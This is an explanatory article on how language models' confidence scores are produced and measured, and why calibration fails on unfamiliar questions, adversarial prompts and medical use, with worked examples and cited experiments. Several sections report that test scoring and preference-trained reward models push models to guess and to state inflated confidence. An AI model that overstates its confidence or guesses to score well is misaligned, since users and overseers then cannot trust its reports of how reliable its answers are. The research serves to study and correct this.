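# Language models' confidence scores on unfamiliar inputs, under adversarial prompts and in healthcare

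## What a confidence score is and how it is checked

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word (a token). Chatbots, search assistants and coding tools run on such models. Their wrong answers are as fluent as their right ones, so a reader who cannot check the content has little basis for telling them apart. Confidence scores are meant to help. A confidence score is a number or phrase that people take to express how likely an answer is to be correct. For example, a clinic might let software file a letter automatically when the score is above 0.9 and send every other letter to a nurse. This works only if answers scored 0.9 are correct about 90% of the time.

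Developers seldom publish evidence on whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports gave results on dozens of capability and safety tests but no such evidence. The paper offers this as an illustration, not a complete survey, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 report did include figures on the match. Much of the evidence therefore comes from separate research papers. It is scarcest where a wrong score does the most damage: on questions unlike those anyone has checked, under prompts worded to distort the score, and in medicine.

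### Five ways to get a score

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one, which is called verbalised confidence. A prompt tells the model to answer and then add a number from 0 to 100, and software extracts the number from the reply. This requires only the ability to send and read text. The number normally comes with or after the answer, but a prompt can also ask for it beforehand. *Position* (2026) treats that as a separate case, because before there is an answer, the number has to match the model's success rate over repeated attempts at the same question. The method depends on the model following the instruction. On 50 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the experiments in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) recovered a usable number from GPT-4.1-mini in only three cases.

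Token-probability confidence needs no extra question. At each step the model computes a probability for every token it could write next, and the probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is the product over its *T* tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The score can be computed once the model has answered, provided the model's supplier shares the token probabilities. Multiplying these probabilities gives long answers low scores simply because they are long, so researchers often take the *T*-th root of the product, where *T* is the number of tokens. Three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73 as a product and 0.9 after taking the root. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.58 for one small DeepSeek model when the score sums the log-probabilities,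 which is equivalent to the product, and 0.38 when it averages them, which is equivalent to the root. A more basic problem is that the score measures the probability of one particular wording, so equivalent answers such as "Paris" and "the city of Paris" split the probability between them.

P(True) avoids most of that. After the model has answered, it receives a second prompt containing the question and the proposed answer, and judges whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability that the model gives to "true". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced both this score and the next one, P(IK). P(True) requires token probabilities but no training. The software still has to add up the probabilities of "True", "TRUE" and the same word with a space in front, because they are different tokens.

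P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is a confidence score computed before the model answers. Researchers add a small output unit to the model and train it on questions for which they have already measured how often the model answers correctly. The unit then uses the question alone to predict how likely the model is to answer correctly. This method requires more access than any other here, because researchers must be able to modify the model as well as query it.

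The last method is to ask the model the same question several times, sampling its words at random, and measure how often it gives the same answer. The score is calculated from the text of the answers alone, after they are generated. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which the model generates eight solutions to each mathematics problem, solutions with mathematically equal final answers are grouped together, and the largest group's share of the eight is used as the confidence score. The paper adds that this share measures consistency and is not the model's probability for the correct answer. A model with a fixed misconception can give the same wrong answer eight times and receive a score of 1.0.

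The choice of method often depends on what a model's interface returns. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) lists the interfaces of OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock among those that do not return token probabilities, which leaves verbalised confidence and repeated sampling. In its tests, a verbalised number cost 1.7 times as much as a bare answer, and four samples cost four times as much. It is unclear whether paying more gives a better score. On 50 graduate-level science questions, *When LLMs Agree* compared agreement, verbalised confidence and P(True) for the same model. Agreement had the highest correlation with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 and 0.19), and verbalised confidence was best for deciding which answers to withhold, but all the differences were within wide margins of error.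 A model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated verbalised confidence, or the reverse, so a finding about one kind of score is little evidence about the others.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores can be good in two senses. They are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that about 80% of answers scored 0.8 are correct. They discriminate if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones, whatever the level of the scores. Scores can have one property without the other. A thermometer that reads ten degrees too high is miscalibrated but still separates warm days from cold ones. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

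Write *c* for the confidence in an answer and *z* for the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts *N* answers into groups (bins) of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

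The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

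$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so adding 0.1 to every score doesn't change it.

In an invented example, a model answers 100 familiar questions, 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6. It then answers 100 unfamiliar questions, again with 60 at 0.9 and 40 at 0.6.

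| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Right among the 60 answers at 0.9 | 54 | 27 |
| Right among the 40 answers at 0.6 | 24 | 12 |
| Average confidence | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.39 |
| Brier score | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Errors among answers at 0.9 | 10% | 55% |

On the familiar set, accuracy equals the confidence score in both groups (54 of 60 is 0.9, 24 of 40 is 0.6), so ECE is zero. On the unfamiliar set, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.45 and 0.30, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.39. AUROC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher score, with ties counted as half. The familiar set has 78 × 22 = 1,716 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 864 of them and the scores tie in 708, so AUROC is (864 + 354) / 1,716, or about 0.71. On the unfamiliar set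 it is about 0.58.

Suppose the clinic's software accepts every answer with a confidence score of 0.9. It accepts 60 out of 100 answers on both familiar and unfamiliar questions, and the screen looks the same for both. Of those 60 answers, 6 are wrong on the familiar questions and 33 are wrong on the unfamiliar ones.

Relabelling the scores can repair part of this damage. Someone who has graded answers from the unfamiliar set can change 0.9 to 0.45 and 0.6 to 0.30, which returns ECE to zero. AUROC stays at 0.58 because relabelling does not change the order of the scores. The Brier score after relabelling is 0.233, barely better than the 0.238 a model would get by stating the overall average, 0.39, for every question. For anyone who needs to pick out the bad answers, the loss of discrimination is a worse failure than the overconfidence, though it is less visible.

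### Weaknesses of the measures

ECE is the most common of these figures and the easiest to get a good value on with uninformative scores. In the familiar set, a model that stated 0.78 for every answer would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. *Re-Examining Calibration* (Si, Min and colleagues, 2022) showed that a standard way of correcting confidence scores can have a similar effect on a real system. The study rescaled a question-answering system's confidence with a single constant, tuned on one question set, and tested the result on another, HotpotQA. In one configuration ECE fell from 0.41 to about 0.13, but the rescaled confidences all lay between 0.1 and 0.5, with right and wrong answers mixed together. The paper proposed a different measure, which takes the average shortfall from 1 on right answers and the average excess over 0 on wrong answers and weights the two equally. The rescaling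 barely changed this measure (0.457 before, 0.455 after). It measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones rather than calibration, so the familiar set above gets 0.44 despite being perfectly calibrated.

Opposite errors inside a group also cancel. Suppose a group covers confidence scores from 0.8 to 0.9 and contains 50 answers at 0.81, all of them right, and 50 at 0.89, of which 35 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the measured error is zero. Putting the two values in separate groups raises the measured error to 0.19 and shows that the more confident answers are less accurate. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, grouping can hide calibration error but cannot add to it. For an image classifier, they found an error of about 0.02 with the usual 15 groups and at least twice that with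 finer ones.

Limited data has the opposite effect and inflates ECE. Chance alone moves each group's accuracy away from its confidence, and because ECE takes absolute values, these deviations add up instead of cancelling out. In the example, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.04 on a fresh set of 100 familiar questions. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the effect by simulation, using a squared version of the measure and confidence values modelled on image classifiers. A perfectly calibrated model looked clearly miscalibrated in samples of 200. With fewer than 500 examples, a test could reliably detect only errors above 10 percentage points, and detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 examples. An ECE of 0.05 on a few hundred questions is therefore weak evidence about a model's calibration,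 while the 0.39 in the worked example is far larger than chance would produce.

The choice of groups tends to affect small differences between methods, while large errors remain under most choices. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, found that the ranking of repair methods changed drastically with the details of the measure. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), however, Llama 3's ECE on non-English questions stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% as the number of groups varied from 10 to 25. Roelofs and colleagues recommend groups of equal size, and as many of them as possible while accuracy still rises from each group to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses this procedure for language models.

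A model's accuracy also affects its ECE. If two models state 1.0 for every answer, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, their ECEs are 0.1 and 0.4, even though they report confidence identically. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of models after equalising accuracy, for instance by keeping only the questions that both got right or both got wrong. The model that had looked better calibrated often lost its lead. A claim that a newer or larger model is "better calibrated" may therefore mean only that it makes fewer mistakes. This is less of a problem when comparing one model's results on two sets of questions, because accuracy falling while confidence stays the same is the failure being studied.

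The Brier score avoids the grouping problems. It combines calibration with how well the confidence scores separate answers that are likely to be right from those that are not, and a model gets the best expected Brier score by stating its true chance of being right. But a single Brier score is hard to interpret. A perfectly calibrated model can still score above zero (the familiar set has 0.15), and a poorly calibrated one can score well. *Beyond the Final Layer* reports that Llama 3 had the worst ECE of any language tested on Chinese questions, but nearly the best Brier score outside English. A model that states 0.42 every time and is almost always wrong has an ECE of 0.42 but a Brier score of only 0.18, because the Brier score squares each error.

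All these measures treat confidence as continuous from 0 to 1, but verbalised confidence clusters on a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. The models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Agreement among samples is also a coarse measure, because eight samples, for example, allow only multiples of one eighth.

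Coarse confidence scores limit which thresholds an operator can set for withholding answers. In a test where Qwen3-32B labelled film-review sentences as positive or negative, Merdjanovska and colleagues found only eight distinct confidence values, and more than half of the scores were exactly 95%. Withholding 23.6% of the answers brought accuracy on the rest to 97.9%, but reaching 98% required withholding 39.7%, because no threshold existed in between. Coarse scores also make it harder to compare methods. The researchers ranked five methods by how accuracy rises as more answers are withheld. Agreement among four samples ranked first or last depending on whether they connected the few available points with sloping lines or with steps. They argue for steps, which seems right because sloping lines imply thresholds that an operator cannot choose.

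### Hard, unfamiliar and unanswerable questions

The word "difficult" is often used for three properties of questions that can occur separately. A question is hard for a model if the model usually gets it wrong. Multiplying two twelve-digit numbers without a calculator may be hard, even though arithmetic is common in the training data. A question is unfamiliar if it differs in source or kind from the model's training data. A question about a village library's closing time is unfamiliar, but it isn't hard for a model that is given the library's web page. A question is unanswerable if it assumes something false (the year in which a childless person's daughter married) or omits necessary information (the right dose for a patient whose weight and age aren't given).

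A good score should be low for a hard question. For an unfamiliar one, it should equal the model's success rate on such questions, which may well be high if the model's general skills carry over. A system that lowered its confidence on everything new would be safe, but its scores would often be too low. For an unanswerable question, any specific answer should get a score near zero, while the statement "this has no answer" should get a high one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use the standard distinction between uncertainty that comes from the question, for example because it is ambiguous, and uncertainty from missing knowledge, which more training or a document search could reduce. They recommend that the model decline to answer in the first case and look up information in the second.

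Researchers can confuse these properties in an experiment without noticing. If a model's average confidence drops on a set of obscure questions, the drop doesn't show whether the model detected that the questions are obscure or only that they look like questions people generally find hard. Kadavath and colleagues raise this doubt about their own measure, P(IK).

### What counts as out-of-distribution

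Unfamiliar input is called out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs from some reference data. For a classifier trained on labelled photographs of ten animals, the reference is those photographs. Commercial language models are trained on a large part of the public internet and on material that their developers keep secret. *AP-OOD* (2026) says that the breadth and secrecy of the data, along with the several phases of training, make it unclear which distribution is the reference. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, calls a general definition of out-of-distribution for such models very difficult, if not impossible, but considers one feasible for a specific use with a clear context. Mistakes about which inputs are unfamiliar usually make a model look better than it is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model can look robust because the benchmark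 resembles its training data.

A few researchers use less realistic setups to make sure that test inputs are unfamiliar to the model. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small model from scratch on machine-written children's stories, which should contain no spelling mistakes, and then adds typing errors to the test stories. *OODBench* (2026), which covers models that read images, checks its claim of novelty only against models with published training data. Researchers testing GPT-5.2 can't use either method, so most studies rely on proxies for unfamiliarity.

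One stand-in for unfamiliar input is a new task. For example, researchers tune a score on trivia questions and test it on arithmetic. The test questions are certainly unlike those used to tune the score, but the underlying model may have been trained on any amount of arithmetic. For many users, the difference from the tuning questions is what matters, because a hospital can check whether its patients' questions resemble those on which it set its threshold, even if it never learns what the model was trained on. Another stand-in is a rare entity, such as a minor river or a little-known footballer, with rarity estimated from page views or from counts in public text. These estimates give a scale of familiarity with no sharp boundary, and rare facts tend to be hard as well as unfamiliar.

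Recent events offer a firmer guarantee that an input is unfamiliar, since a model cannot have read about something that happened after its training ended. A newer model may have been trained on the same events, though, and some answers can be guessed from the past (the holder of an office is usually still the holder a month later). Invented entities, such as a drug name that a researcher made up, are certain to be absent from the training data unless the test set has leaked into it. But a question about an invented drug has no right answer, so it tests how the model responds to unanswerable questions as much as to unfamiliar ones. If the model names a use for every made-up drug, all its answers are wrong, so ECE equals its average confidence and AUROC is undefined, because there are no right answers to compare with the wrong ones.

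## Why calibration on familiar questions does not carry over: the theoretical arguments

Calibration is an average over a set of questions, so it depends on the questions as well as the model. The same model can be perfectly calibrated on one set and poorly calibrated on another.

### A change in the mix of questions

Suppose a model answers questions about common drugs and rare drugs, and gives every answer a confidence score of 0.8. It is right on 90% of the common-drug questions and 50% of the rare-drug questions. On a test set where 75% of the questions are about common drugs, its accuracy is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80, so the score is perfectly calibrated. At a specialist clinic where 80% of the questions are about rare drugs, its accuracy is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. The score is now 22 percentage points too high, even though the model's accuracy on each kind of drug hasn't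 changed.

Relabelling the score to match accuracy on the test set leaves it at 0.8, because accuracy there was 0.8. Relabelling it to match accuracy on the clinic's own questions would change it to 0.58, which is correct on average for the clinic but 32 points too low for common drugs and 8 points too high for rare ones.

Separate scores of 0.9 for common drugs and 0.5 for rare ones would stay calibrated under any mix of the two, as long as accuracy on each kind of drug held steady. But if the clinic's patients also have more complicated histories, accuracy might fall to 0.7 on common drugs and 0.3 on rare ones, and both scores would then be 0.2 too high.

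| | Test set (75% common) | Clinic (20% common) | Clinic, with lower accuracy on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| ECE with one score of 0.8 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| ECE with separate scores of 0.9 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

A developer who knows which drugs are rare can fix the middle column using the original test set, but fixing the last column requires graded answers from the clinic.

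Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, found a real case of the same pattern in an older model, Mistral-7B. They asked it for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and measured its confidence in each answer by the answer's consistency with repeated samples. Confidence was close to accuracy over the whole set, but the match was worse for less famous people. It was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Someone who checked only the overall figure would not have known that the confidence scores were unreliable for Indian biographies.

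The quantity in the paper's title measures what ECE misses here. Let *s* be the score, *c* the average accuracy of all answers with that score, and *q* the true chance of being right on a particular question. The expected Brier score then splits into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(s-c)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(c-q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

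On the drug test set the parts are 0, 0.03 and 0.13. The 0.03 is the grouping loss, which comes from giving common and rare drugs the same score, and it turns into calibration error once the mix of common and rare drugs changes. A small grouping loss is only limited reassurance, however. For the birth dates, Chen and colleagues could compute only a lower bound, which was less than 2% of the Brier score despite the failures by nationality. They propose correcting each group separately, which requires graded answers from every group that will matter later.

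The mixture argument assumes only that the score misses some difference in accuracy between kinds of question, and that the proportions of those kinds change. The change can lead to underconfidence as well as overconfidence. If 95% of the clinic's questions concerned common drugs, accuracy would be 0.88 and a score of 0.8 would be too low. The argument doesn't apply to a score that equals the true chance of being right on each individual question, because such a score would stay calibrated under any mix. The other arguments give reasons to doubt that language models produce such scores.

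### Confidence as predicted text

When a model writes "90% sure", it produces the number as it does the rest of its reply, by predicting likely text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), which argues for building models on numerical records instead of text, concludes that a language model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. On this view, the number reflects how sure people usually sound about a topic. That could work quite well on familiar questions, because people tend to sound sure of widely known facts, which are also common in the training data. It could fail badly on specialist questions. Experts who write textbooks on rare metabolic disorders sound sure because they know the subject, and a model could reproduce their assurance without having their knowledge.

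Some evidence fits this account. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) compared written confidence scores with token probabilities in older models and found a weak correlation that varied with the questions. For one GPT model, the two rose and fell together on one question set and were almost unrelated on another. So the written scores were not simply a report of the model's token probabilities.

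On this account, a model's verbalised confidence could still be useful. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested two model families on 100 trivia questions and found AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for verbalised confidence, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement among samples. These figures rest on only nine wrong answers from one model and eight from the other. They also fit both explanations, since a model that copied how sure people usually sound could do well on popular trivia.

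*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) proposes a more direct check. For each test question, the method retrieves ten training examples related to the question and answer, and ten related to the request for confidence and the confidence statement. It then estimates which group had more influence on the stated confidence. If the second group did, the stated confidence depends more on general phrases of confidence than on material about the subject.

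The argument assumes that no later training has tied the model's stated confidence to its own record of right and wrong answers. Developers can do this by grading a model's answers and training it to state confidence scores that match its success rate. Experiments are then needed to find out whether the scores still match on questions outside that training.

### What training rewards

Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining) and then adjust its behaviour with further training (post-training). In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why pretraining favours a weak kind of calibration. A model is calibrated in this sense if the texts to which it gives a probability above a certain cut-off make up the same share of its own output as of the training text. If the two shares differ, multiplying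 the model's probabilities for those texts by a constant would reduce its training error, so a well-trained model should already have closed the gap. This condition is much weaker than a low ECE because it concerns a single cut-off, and even a model that knew nothing and gave every text the same probability would meet it.

The result also concerns text like the training text. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) gives its own version of the argument, in which learning to match the data produces calibrated probabilities when the training data represent the task. That condition may not hold for unfamiliar questions.

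The same theory implies that a calibrated pretrained model makes many errors on rare facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to make up at least about 20% of birthdays. The bound applies only to facts that follow no pattern and to the model before post-training, which could in principle train it to decline such questions.

They argue that the way developers grade models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability *p* of being right expects *p* points from answering and zero from declining, so it should always answer, even at *p* = 0.01. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs *L* points. Answering then beats declining only when

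$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

To make a model answer only when its confidence is above a threshold *t*, the grader sets the penalty for a wrong answer to *t*/(1 − *t*). The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.) Nine of the ten popular tests examined in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know".

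Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) add an experiment in the peer-reviewed successor, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 4,326 short factual questions and told the models how much credit they would get for declining to answer. The models declined more often as the credit rose, but not often enough. When the credit was equivalent to a 3-point or 9-point penalty for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher.

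This incentive does the most harm on unfamiliar questions. A model that always answers makes few errors where it is right 90% of the time, but mostly errors where it is right 10% of the time. The argument assumes that test scores shape how developers build and select models, which is plausible, but the experiment did not measure this. The argument also explains why a model would guess, but not why it would overstate its confidence, because the scoring gives no more credit for writing "95%" beside a guess than for writing an honest "10%".

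Training on human preferences may supply that missing reward. People choose between pairs of answers, a second program (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made two copies of each answer and attached a random high confidence score (7 to 10 out of 10) to one and a random low score (0 to 3) to the other. The reward models they tested consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, even for answers that people had rejected. Language models also gave high confidence scores more often after preference training than before it.

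The experiment used small models from 2023 and 2024, and it tested numerical confidence scores rather than confident wording. Data for training reward models seldom include such scores, so the bias may not come directly from people's choices. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a later review, repeats the broader claim that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and that reward models learn this preference. The bias can also be corrected. When Leng and colleagues retrained a reward model to prefer high confidence scores on good answers and low ones on bad answers, the resulting language model's ECE on school mathematics problems was 6.4 points lower than with ordinary preference training.

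Reward-based training can distort token probabilities even if nobody prefers a confident tone. If one answer to a type of question is right 60% of the time, always giving that answer earns the most reward, so training pushes its probability towards 1 while its accuracy stays at 0.6. Xie and colleagues compared methods of training Qwen3-4B on the same data. Training it to imitate correct answers cut average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, while two methods based on rewards or preferences made its confidence less reliable. They trained and tested on the same seven tasks, so the results don't show whether the improvement carries over to unfamiliar ones.

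Reward arguments of this kind also predict overconfidence on familiar questions. A developer can measure and correct that overconfidence, but any change in the mix of questions could make the correction inaccurate.

### High confidence far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves mathematically that some neural networks become more confident as inputs move away from their training data. The proof concerns classifiers built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region its score for every class is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

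Now take an input *x* and multiply it by a larger and larger number *α*. Because there are only finitely many regions, *αx* eventually enters one and never leaves it. From then on the gaps between the class scores grow in proportion to *α*. The network converts the scores *f* into probabilities with an exponential formula, so for some class *k*

$$\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} \to 1 \quad \text{as } \alpha \to \infty$$

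With two classes, a gap of 1 between their scores gives a confidence of 0.73, a gap of 5 gives 0.993 and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided no two classes have identical linear parts in any region. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only delays the rise in confidence.

The proof works only for inputs that can be scaled up without limit, and Hein and colleagues note that it does not directly apply even to images, whose pixel values have a maximum. It applies still less to language models, because a prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed list and cannot be multiplied by a number. Language models also contain operations that are not piecewise linear, and most of these models rescale their internal values at every layer. Finally, a question about an obscure footballer consists of ordinary words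 in an ordinary order, so it need not be geometrically far from the training data.

The more modest point that carries over is that good performance on the training data doesn't by itself make a network unsure on unfamiliar inputs, which depends on the network's design. The same paper proves that another type of network, whose units respond only to inputs near stored examples, gives almost equal probability to every class far from its data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class to a classifier also prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the data.

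### The case for transfer

These arguments don't rule out a general internal signal of how well a model can answer. Pretraining penalizes misplaced certainty on every topic in the data, and one signal shared across topics might reduce that penalty more efficiently than a separate one for each. If such a signal exists and the confidence score uses it, the score could remain informative on questions unlike any that developers have checked.

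*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites findings that models compute and store a confidence signal while they answer, but also that the internal signal of accuracy is separate from the one behind the stated number. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) likewise reports that the components responsible for inflated numbers respond to the chosen answer largely regardless of whether it is right. A model could therefore hold useful information about its errors and still state 95% confidence in every wrong answer.

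Researchers can test the two views against each other by putting the same questions to two models that have learned different facts. If the scores copy how sure people sound, they should be similar for both models, but if they reflect each model's own uncertainty, they should differ where the models' knowledge differs. Researchers can create such a pair by training two copies of a model on different invented facts, then asking both copies about all of the facts in the same words.

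Another test is to train a score on trivia and apply it to arithmetic or law. A fair test compares questions that people find about equally hard, because otherwise a score that only reflected how hard a question looks could get a high AUROC. AUROC matters more than ECE here, because mapping the scores to new probabilities can correct a poor ECE but can't restore a lost ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

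## Experiments that train confidence on some tasks and test it on others

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on trivia to predict P(IK), its chance of answering a question correctly. They then compared its predictions with its success at arithmetic, programming and other tasks.

### A score trained only on trivia

Their largest model had 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). For each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, the model wrote 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training data included 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". The researchers then trained the whole model and the small added output unit to predict these labels.

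They tested the score on new trivia questions, LAMBADA (supplying the last word of a passage), arithmetic, writing short Python functions, and GSM8K (school math word problems). For comparison, they trained another version on all of these tasks except GSM8K.

| Test set | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
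| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

AUROC here measures how well the score separates questions that the model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong.

The trivia-trained score had a higher AUROC on arithmetic than on trivia (0.928 against 0.864), so its ranking carried over, but its values were poorly calibrated. Its Brier score was worse on arithmetic, and training on arithmetic cut it from 0.194 to 0.042. Recalibrating the scores on a few hundred graded arithmetic answers could have corrected much of this error. The high AUROC may overstate how well the method works, though, because a set that mixes very easy sums with very hard ones is easy to rank.

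On LAMBADA, the model's confidence scores were uniformly low and only weakly separated what it got right from what it got wrong (AUROC 0.606). Its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 0.5 every time. Rescaling the scores can't do much to fix the weak separation.

Outside trivia, most of the miscalibration was underconfidence. The arguments that reward-based training causes overconfidence don't apply here, because these models had only pretraining and the P(IK) training. On GSM8K, the version trained on trivia was mostly underconfident, while the version trained on four tasks was overconfident, even though its calibration was better overall. A developer who had noticed the underconfidence and added a fixed amount to every score would have made the second version worse. (The GSM8K Brier scores look better than they should, as Kadavath and colleagues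 point out, because the model failed most of the problems and a low score is then nearly always right.)

Larger models generally had higher AUROCs on the unfamiliar tasks. Even for the largest, however, training on a task helped a great deal.

The score also changed with information in the prompt, although the training questions came without any. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model had a P(IK) of 18%. This rose to 78% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article. The researchers also added hints to GSM8K problems, and the score tended to rise as the hints showed more of a correct solution. Hints from the model's own failed solutions led to lower scores than correct hints but were still partly misleading, and hints written for a different problem reduced the score. P(IK) therefore depended on more than the question's topic,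 but it did not reliably distinguish sound arguments from unsound ones.

### What a model learns to say when it doesn't know

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on arithmetic problems, using its own success rate as the target. The model stayed moderately calibrated when the type of problem changed, but the researchers left other subjects to future work. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues trained an additional output to judge a model's answers. *R-Tuning* (2023) added expressions of uncertainty to training questions that the model could not answer, and reported that the refusal behavior carried over to unseen tasks. In *Thermometer* (2024), Shen, Das and colleagues trained a separate model on several tasks to correct a language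 model's confidence, and reported better calibration on new tasks.

These results leave open what a model falls back on when it has no relevant knowledge. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that it depends on the unfamiliar examples in its later training. A model can't easily learn the answers to questions about things it has never come across. It can still reduce its training error by learning the best single response to all of them:

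$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in U} L(P, s_i)$$

Here *U* is the set of unfamiliar training examples, *s*<sub>i</sub> is the target for example *i*, and *L* is the training error. If the task is to predict whether an answer is right, the best single response is the share of answers in *U* that are right.

In one experiment, researchers trained two versions of Llama 2 7B to judge whether answers were correct. In both sets of training data, half of the answers to familiar questions were right. The answers to unfamiliar questions were all right in one set and all wrong in the other. As test questions became less familiar, the first version's judgements drifted towards "right" and the second's towards "wrong", regardless of whether the answers were correct.

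A related experiment shows that it matters which training questions are answered with "I don't know." A model trained to give this reply to unfamiliar trivia questions gave it more often as test questions became less familiar. When the researchers assigned the same number of these replies to training questions regardless of familiarity, the model's replies no longer varied with how familiar the test questions were.

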